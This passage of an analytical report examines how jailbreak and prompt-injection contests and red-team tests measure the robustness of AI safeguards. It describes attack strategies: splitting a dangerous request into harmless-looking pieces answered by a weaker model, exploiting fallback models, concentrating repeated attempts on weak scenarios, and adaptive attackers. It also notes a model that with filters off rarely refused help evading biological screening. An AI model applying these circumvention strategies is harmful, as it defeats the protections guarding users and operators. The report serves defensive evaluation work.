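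These features all make products look weaker than they are, but the prizes have the opposite effect. They came to about $86 per participant in both the 2026 arena ($40,000 in total) and the 2025 agent challenge ($171,800). Someone whose attack would earn far more from crime has good reason not to enter it. Contests also end after a few weeks, while criminals can work on a popular product for as long as people use it.

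Most contests score one model at a time, but an attacker can combine several. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to produce attacks on known software flaws, and never got a complete attack from that model alone. But in four sessions, its testers got a working attack by splitting the job into requests that looked harmless and having a weaker model supply the dangerous steps. Anthropic expects weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1's help. Running the weaker model alone on the same four tasks would test this.

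A product can also have weaknesses that its main model lacks. When a safety filter blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, may answer instead. In Shade's coding test, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that got a valid response, and attacks on those succeeded 9.77% of the time. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A contest that tested Fable 5.1 alone might have reported a rate near zero for a product that Shade could hijack about one time in eleven. (The 369 may have been unusually weak attacks, since they were the ones that hadn't set off the filter.)

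Whether a contest score overstates or understates the real risk to a system probably depends on the target. A family's email assistant will rarely face anyone as persistent as a contest entrant, so the score is likely to overstate its risk. A bank's payment agent may face attackers with more time, more money and better tools than any contest entrant has.

### From one attempt to a campaign

Participants in the 2026 arena succeeded on 0.5% of attempts against the most robust model. At that rate, an attacker who makes n independent attempts has a 1 − 0.995^n chance of succeeding at least once, which is 39% for 100 attempts and 99% for 1,000.

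Real attempts aren't independent, partly because some targets are much harder than others. Shade made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios. The table compares how many scenarios it broke with how many it would have broken, on average, if every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

| Model tested | Success per attempt | Scenarios broken if all attempts were alike | Scenarios actually broken |
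| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 40 | 27 |
| Fable 5.1 with probes | 2.05% | 39 | 18 |
| Opus 5 with probes | 0.39% | 22 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 18 | 7 |

The formula therefore overstates the danger from an attacker who is stuck with one target, but the same unevenness helps an attacker who can choose among targets. Suppose an agent does ten kinds of task, and attacks succeed 5% of the time on one kind and never on the other nine, for an average of 0.5%. An attacker who has to spend 100 attempts on one randomly chosen kind has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance rises to 40% if the attacker spreads the attempts evenly over all ten kinds, and to 99% if the attacker knows which kind is weak and spends every attempt on it.

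Attackers also learn from their failures, which raises their chance of success over time, and they can reuse an attack once it works. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes. If the average success rate is 0.5%, such an email will hijack five assistants on average. If the assistants all run the same model, their outcomes are probably linked. The average would still be five, but most emails might hijack no assistants and an occasional one might hijack hundreds.

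Detection lowers the chance of success. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure has a chance c of getting the attacker banned for good. The chance of succeeding before a ban is

p / (p + (1 − p)c).

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of succeeding (p) and a 1% chance of getting the attacker banned (c), an attacker with one account has at most a 33% chance of succeeding, however long they are willing to continue. Raising c to 10% lowers that chance to 5%. With five accounts, the chances rise to 87% and 22%, so the value of a ban depends heavily on how hard it is to return.

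Failed attacks can also have milder consequences. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. If failed jailbreaks lead to a flag, each failure makes the user's next attempt less likely to work.

Since these effects pull in different directions, testers should measure how the chance of a successful attack grows with repeated attempts instead of calculating it from the success rate of a single attempt. VentureBeat reports such a measurement for Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one in 25 would almost certainly have succeeded, but the measured chance of at least one success was only 78.6% after 200 attempts. With safeguards, it was 57.1% after 200 attempts.

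### A test procedure

A security test most needs an attacker who adapts to the defense and has a stated budget. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published defenses this way, although most had looked nearly perfect against static attack sets. The gap between static and adaptive attacks persists in newer models. In *Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Opus 4.8 stopped nearly all attacks that disguised a request in a fixed way, but a program that searched for better wordings broke it on 11.5% of 7,826 harmful requests.

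The budget has to include the attacker's training as well as its number of attempts. Gray Swan trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, then ran it on the same 40 coding scenarios, again with 200 attempts each. The figures are success rates per attempt with the models' extended reasoning on.

| Model tested | Earlier Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes |
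| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |

Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker and much less safe against the stronger one. A buyer who had seen only the earlier attacker's results would have wrongly expected Opus 5 to be the safer choice against a skilled opponent. Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test because it had trained on the test scenarios, and doesn't expect real attackers to do as well. That expectation is reasonable for a one-off attack on an unfamiliar system, but less so for a widely sold product that anyone can practise attacking.

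Even these tests may not be fully adaptive. Gray Swan trained the earlier version of Shade against older Claude models and then ran it unchanged on the new ones. An attacker trained directly against Fable 5.1 and its filters would be a harder test.

The number of attempts also limits what a developer can claim. If n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. To show that another 1,000 attempts would have at most a 5% chance of producing any success, a developer must show that the rate is below about 0.005%, which takes nearly 60,000 consecutive failures. The 6,000 failures that Willison wrote about are compatible with a 39% chance of at least one success in the next 1,000 attempts, even if the attackers are no more skilled.

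Besides the success rate, testers should report the effort needed for a first success, in attempts, hours and money, and count the effort spent on failed searches. Suppose an attacker runs ten searches with a limit of 200 queries each. Four succeed, after 10, 20, 30 and 40 queries, and the other six reach the limit without succeeding. The successful searches took 25 queries on average, but the attacker used 1,300 queries in total, or 325 per success. Averaging only the successful searches therefore understates the queries needed per success by a factor of 13. The averages from the Microsoft-led email contest had the same problem.

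An average over scenarios can hide a weak point, so a report should also give the attack success rate in the worst scenario. In Shade's test of agents that operate a computer screen, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in five of 2,800 attempts, or 0.18%. All five were in one of the 14 scenarios, where the rate was 2.5%. An attacker who found that scenario would need about 40 attempts on average to succeed, instead of 560.

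Testers need a cross-play table to see which side is gaining, and Google has at least part of one. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes a set of adaptive attacks that Google DeepMind runs continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. According to SecurityWeek, one of these attacks succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 in an email scenario and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. These 2025 results show that Gemini became more resistant to that attack, but not how it would have fared against a newer attacker.

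Testing every attacker against every defense is expensive. *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution* notes that every cell in the table requires calls to a language model and suggests testing a sample of opponents. With ten attackers, ten defenses, and 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios per cell, a full table would take 800,000 attempts. But testers who keep the old versions frozen only have to fill in a new row and column each time. An eleventh attacker and an eleventh defense would add 21 cells, or 168,000 attempts.

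Security tests should include some attackers that the developer didn't use in training. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against an automated attacker called GPT-Red, which succeeded in 84% of a set of scenarios it hadn't trained on, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol only about 0.05% of the time. That is strong evidence that the training worked against GPT-Red. But Yang and colleagues' agent, CoDeL, also did well against its training partner and then did worse against new attackers, so GPT-5.6 Sol should be tested against new attackers too.

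Security tests also have to measure how systems handle harmless use, or a developer could pass by blocking everything. Anthropic reports both measures for ordinary chat. On its website, added instructions raised the share of harmful requests that Fable 5.1 handled safely from 94.67% to 99.53%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from zero to 0.34%. Readers can judge whether the added safety justified the extra refusals. They can't make that judgment about the company's prompt-injection probes, because the tables show how many attacks the probes stopped but not how often they interrupted legitimate work.

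Finally, developers should repeat the tests after every repair. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) documents one such repair. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, got early access to OpenAI's model on October 26, with some safeguards switched off. It found that without the outer filters the model rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on October 30. On November 6 it received an updated version, which refused every request in the same test. OpenAI released the model on November 17.

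The outer filters had blocked these requests all along, so a test of the finished product would have missed the weakness. This is a reason to test safeguards one at a time as well as together. The repeat test used the same kind of request, so it shows that OpenAI fixed the reported problem but gives little evidence about whether someone could get around the fix.

A repeat test should also cover attacks that the repair wasn't meant to stop. Fable 5.1's filter was designed to block requests for help with hacking, but it seems to have made the product easier to hijack through prompt injection by passing so much coding work to Opus 4.8.

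### What developers publish

Anthropic publishes much of what this procedure requires. Its September card reports the number of attempts in each injection test, the success rate per attempt and the number of scenarios broken, with and without the probes. On its main outside benchmark, an attacker's chance of success against Fable 5.1 is 0.1% within 1 attempt, 0.7% within 10 and 1.0% within 15. For the best model from another company, the figure at 15 attempts was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%.

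That benchmark is still a static attack set, made of 1,804 attacks from Gray Swan's contests that had worked on many models. Such a set can go out of date quickly. In July, The Decoder reported that attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 2.8% of the time against Fable 5. In September, after Gray Swan added 670 attacks and nine scenarios, the figures were 4.8% and 6.5%. Blocked requests also now went to older models, but Anthropic found that this didn't make attacks on the benchmark more successful, so the new attacks and scenarios probably explain most of the rise.

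Anthropic also stopped reporting benchmark scores for models that contestants had attacked directly. Attacks work better on the model they were written for, so including those models would have made the comparison unfair. But leaving them out removes older defenses that a cross-play table would need.

Anthropic tests for jailbreaks with an automated attacker that can make up to 400 calls to the guarded model. The attacker is told when a filter has blocked it and can return to an earlier point in the conversation. A program checks whether the attack achieved its goal, which is more reliable than using another model as the judge. By this measure, the company found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists sections on prompt injection and outside testing in the more recent card for Fable 5.2.

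It is harder to estimate the risk from a campaign of repeated attacks using OpenAI's figures. TechRepublic reports average success rates for indirect prompt injection from 2.94% to 3.77% across the three GPT-5.6 models. If attempts on the most vulnerable model were independent, there would be a 98% chance that at least one in 100 would succeed. But successes probably cluster, as they did in Shade's tests, and the averages alone don't show how much.

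OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of hacking jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also tests each new model against both old and new attacks, using jailbreaks from earlier rounds and its latest automated red-teamers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for static jailbreaks and for jailbreaks spread over several messages. The company's newest card, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), includes threat modeling, an account of who might misuse the model and how. Testers need something like that to choose a realistic budget.

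Google has described strong test methods, but its model cards can be less informative. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from early 2026, gives content-safety results as changes from an earlier model, so a fall of five percentage points could mean that failures went from 6% to 1% or from 60% to 55%. The results also come from automated tests, not red-teaming. Google does use human red teams elsewhere, for example in its continuing search for new injection attacks on its Workspace office software.

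### Institutes and embedded evaluators

Government institutes can apply the same test to several companies' models, which makes their results easier to compare than the developers' own. The UK AI Security Institute has measured how many hours its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, and has tested models on simulated networks. The institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, worked with Gray Swan and developers on the injection benchmark. The UK institute tested GPT-6 Astra's alignment (whether the model pursues goals its developer didn't intend) and how well people can monitor its reasoning. Those tests matter for safety, but they don't measure how much effort an outsider needs to break the safeguards.

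Since October 2026, some evaluators have had access from inside the companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto them. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

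Embedded evaluators could answer questions that a system card leaves open, such as how many attack programs a company tried before choosing the one it reported, or how long it took to repair a break. It is uncertain whether they will. Mowshowitz describes a METR report from early November that estimated that AI speeds up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. That estimate does not cover attacks on the company's products, and an agreed scope at OpenAI could also exclude them.

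The right to delay publication can be useful when a report describes a working attack. Using it to withhold the success rates too would do more harm, because customers might keep using a product for months without knowing how easily attackers could break it. A company could publish the rates and the budget immediately and withhold the method until it had a fix.

### Whether to release the attacks

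Contest organisers face the same choice with thousands of attacks at once. Debenedetti and colleagues published the chats from their 2024 contest as a dataset. But for attacks that programs have evolved against defenses, *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution* argues that researchers should restrict access to the attacks and publish how well the defenses held, because any method that produces strong attacks for training also supplies them to anyone who wants to use them.

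The main argument for publishing attacks is that defenders can learn from very few examples, as Peng and colleagues showed by retraining a filter on one example of each kind of jailbreak. University researchers and small companies can't run contests with five- or six-figure prizes, so published attacks may be the best training material they can get.

Publication also lets outsiders check what counted as a break. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks of Fable 5.1. Anthropic reviewed them and decided that one was a permitted repair and the other ten consisted of requests its policy allows, even though four of those ten had led to a working attack with another model's help. A reader with a stricter definition of a break could reasonably count those four, but would need the transcripts to decide.

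However, copying an attack takes far less skill than inventing one. The UK institute's experts, for example, broke a model in 10 minutes using a published jailbreak. A benchmark like Gray Swan's makes the problem worse because its builders choose attacks that work on many models, which are also the most useful to steal.

Releasing the attacks would also spoil the benchmark. Developers could train on them, deliberately or by accident, and a low score would then show only that a model had seen the test. Organisers could reduce the problem by publishing some attacks for training and keeping others secret for measurement. The secret attacks would have to differ in kind from the published ones, since a model that has learned one template will probably also stop a slightly reworded copy.

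Waiting for a patch before publishing a flaw, as software researchers often do, works less well for language models. A developer can retrain a model or its filters but can't be sure the fix blocks every variation of an attack, and nobody can fix the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. One company's fix also doesn't protect another company's users, and the attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5 in the 2026 arena often worked on the other models too.

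The harm from publishing an attack also depends on what the attack does. In the 2024 contest's chats, participants tricked GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 into revealing made-up six-character secrets, so publishing the chats gave criminals little. A template that makes current office assistants forward private email is much more dangerous. Organisers could replay attacks on current models, including the popular open-weight ones, and publish those that no longer work on any of them. They could share the rest with developers and government institutes straight away. They would have to include small developers, because the attacks may work best on those developers' models.
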